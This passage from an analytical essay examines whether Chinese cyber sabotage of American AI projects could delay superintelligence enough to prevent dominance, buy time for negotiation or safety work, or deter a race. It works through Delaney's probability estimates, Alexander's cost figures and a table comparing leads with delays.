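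Sabotage might deny the United States the advantage of superintelligence even without delaying the model. Delaney notes that China could tamper with American training, or merely claim to have done so. American officials might then not trust the model enough to use it in military systems.

China also might not need to believe in dominance. One commenter on Delaney's essay thinks China's ordinary wish to keep pace with the United States would be enough to make it try to weaken or steal from American projects. For a government with that motive, every week of delay helps a little, so there is no minimum delay it needs to cause.

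### Gaining time to negotiate or respond

Hendrycks and Khoja want to hold superintelligence off for years, so that governments can agree on a way to check each other's projects. For this purpose, it doesn't matter who is ahead. What counts is when the first AGI arrives, and an attack on the leader can't postpone that beyond the arrival of the next project:

time gained = leader's delay or its lead over the next project, whichever is shorter

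If the leader is two months ahead and an attack delays it by six months, the follower reaches AGI first, two months after the leader would have, so the governments gain only two months. The next project is probably another American company, so an attack on a single company might gain them very little time.

To gain the full six months, the attacker would also have to hold back its own project. Delaney thinks China might do that. If it were worried enough about superintelligence to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own work in exchange for an American slowdown. An attacker that kept racing would be more likely to provoke escalation than talks.

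The time governments would need depends on their goal. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate SALT I, their first agreement to limit strategic weapons. An agreement on AI would also need reliable verification, and Delaney still lists verification methods as something to invest in. A delay of a few months is much too short if talks start from nothing.

A government might need only weeks for something simpler, such as holding an emergency summit, securing a vulnerable network or deciding whether to back a domestic project. A short delay is also more useful to governments that have prepared. If they had already agreed on terms and tested the inspections, two months might be enough to bring an agreement into force.

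### Giving the leader time for safety

A leader that delays the follower can spend the extra time making its AI safe, as the committee in AI 2027 considers doing. By Dean's figures, sabotage would give the United States only about one extra month over all of 2027.

Whether a month is a lot depends on what the leader means by safety. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that under current US proposals, testing whether a model can cause a catastrophe would cost about $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that the full cost, including staff time and delays, would be closer to 1% of training costs. The next round of proposals, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

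Alexander calculates that a 2% cost from the proposed rules would reduce America's computing power from ten times China's to about 9.8 times. He estimates that the tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so the loss would be three to six days. A 10% cost would mean a loss of two weeks to a month. On these figures, the United States could absorb either loss and still lead, and a two-week delay to China would more than offset the time lost to the current proposals.

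Stopping work to solve a serious problem with the AI's goals uses up far more of the lead, because each month of the pause takes a month off it. Nobody can say how long such a pause would have to be. Delaney treats the chance of solving the problem as depending on the time available, but doesn't give a figure, and recommends doing more safety research in advance so that any pause could be shorter.

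A government that wanted a lead this long would again do better to restrict chip sales. Alexander cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about two times. He calculates that a drop from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by roughly eight to 17 months. No plausible cyberattack would delay a Chinese project long enough to make up for that.

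### Deterring the race by threat

Hendrycks and Khoja are the main supporters of deterrence, and Abecassis and the RAND group are its main critics. For deterrence to work, the delay must be long enough to make the leader decide that racing isn't worth it. That decision also depends on how likely the leader thinks the attack is to succeed.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and expects a successful cyberattack to delay it by eight months. Suppose also, for illustration, that it values winning the race at 100, an even outcome with its rival at 60, and coming second at zero. If the chance of a successful attack is *p*, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) and holding back is worth 60, so the leader should hold back only if *p* is more than 40%. If it expects a delay of only two months, it would still be four months ahead after an attack, so no value of *p* would deter it unless it feared what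 might follow the attack or needed a larger lead.

To hold back, a leader must also believe it will get the even outcome. If it expects its rival to keep racing, holding back gains it nothing and the threat has no effect. This is why supporters of MAIM emphasize verification so heavily.

A threat of sabotage can also lead the leader to hide its project instead of slowing it down. Delaney writes that if the United States thought China would probably attack, and that it would then have to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least "not (visibly)".

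### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's 2025 essay puts numbers on the whole chain of events, from Chinese fear to American retreat. It has three premises:

- China expects to lose its standing as a great power, or the Communist Party expects to lose control of it, if the United States alone has superintelligence. Delaney gives this 70%.
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months. He gives this 60%.
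- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this 60% as well.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which is the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months and the United States then gives in. Delaney describes it as the chance of the delay, but the second premise already includes the delay, so by his own definitions the delay's probability is 70% × 60%, or 42%.

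Delaney multiplies the figures because he considers the premises "largely independent". They don't need to be independent if each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, as the wording suggests, because such probabilities can always be multiplied. But it matters whether the figures do assume this, since Delaney also points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the third premise affects the second.

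If the figures were instead separate estimates for each premise, the combined probability could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It would be highest if the same conditions made all three premises true. For example, if each of the later premises had a 75% chance once the earlier ones were true, the combined probability would be 39%.

Two readers of Delaney's essay disagreed with its figures in opposite directions. One put the chance that China would be afraid at 90%, that it would turn to milder attacks such as cyberattacks at 95%, and that the United States would back down at 70%. Multiplied together, these give about 60%. This reader expected the premises to be "very highly correlated", since a long campaign of cyberattacks would be a sign that the attacks were working. The 60% doesn't require a six-month delay, though, and the reader mainly doubted that the attacks would slow the United States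 much at all.

The other reader thought 70% was too high for the first premise. In this reader's view, older party officials would find the idea of superintelligence outlandish, and Chinese technology executives could always assure them that China was only slightly behind. Lowering the first premise to 40% and keeping the others the same would reduce the result to 14%.

For cyber sabotage, the larger problem is that Delaney's second premise covers much more than computer attacks. It also includes covert damage to data centers, the killing of researchers, and attacks with missiles or nuclear weapons. Delaney expects China to be much less likely to take the severe actions, but those are the most capable of causing a six-month delay. A single cyberattack would probably cause a delay of a few days to three months.

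The 60% can't be divided without knowing how much of it Delaney would assign to cyberattacks alone. If, purely for illustration, cyberattacks had a 10% chance of causing a six-month delay, the first two premises together would have a probability of 7% instead of 42%.

### Leads and delays compared

The table below compares three leads with three delays. Each lead is measured at the milestone, and each delay is what remains after the victim has made up as much time as it can. In the safety column, the leader attacks the follower. In the other columns, the follower attacks the leader, which does not retaliate.

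Only the threshold for overtaking follows from the definitions. The rest are illustrative:

- **Dominance:** the leader needs a lead of at least five months, and the attack has to bring it below that.
- **Negotiation:** the first AGI has to arrive at least two months later than it would have, and the follower doesn't hold its own project back.
- **Safety:** the leader wants to stop for six months and still finish at least one month ahead.
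- **Deterrence:** the leader believes the threat, and holds back if it expects to lose its whole lead.

| Lead | Delay | Overtake the leader | Prevent dominance | Time to negotiate | Time for safety | Deter the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 weeks | No | Not needed | No | No | No |
| 2 months | 2 months | Tie | Not needed | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 months | 6 months | Yes | Not needed | Yes, but only 2 months | Yes | Yes |
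| 6 months | 2 weeks | No | No | No | No | No |
| 6 months | 2 months | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 months | 6 months | Tie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 months | 2 weeks | No | No | No | Not needed | No |
| 12 months | 2 months | No | No | Yes | Not needed | No |
| 12 months | 6 months | No | No | Yes | Not needed | No |

"Not needed" means the situation meets the threshold without an attack. A leader two months ahead is too close to its rival to dominate it, and a leader 12 months ahead can make the six-month stop without losing its lead.

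Small changes in the thresholds would change some of the entries. If a three-month lead were enough for dominance, a two-month delay would no longer prevent it when the leader is six months ahead. If governments needed a year to negotiate, every entry in that column would be "No". The two-week delay fails every test here, but it would be enough to decide a race in which the two projects were a week apart.
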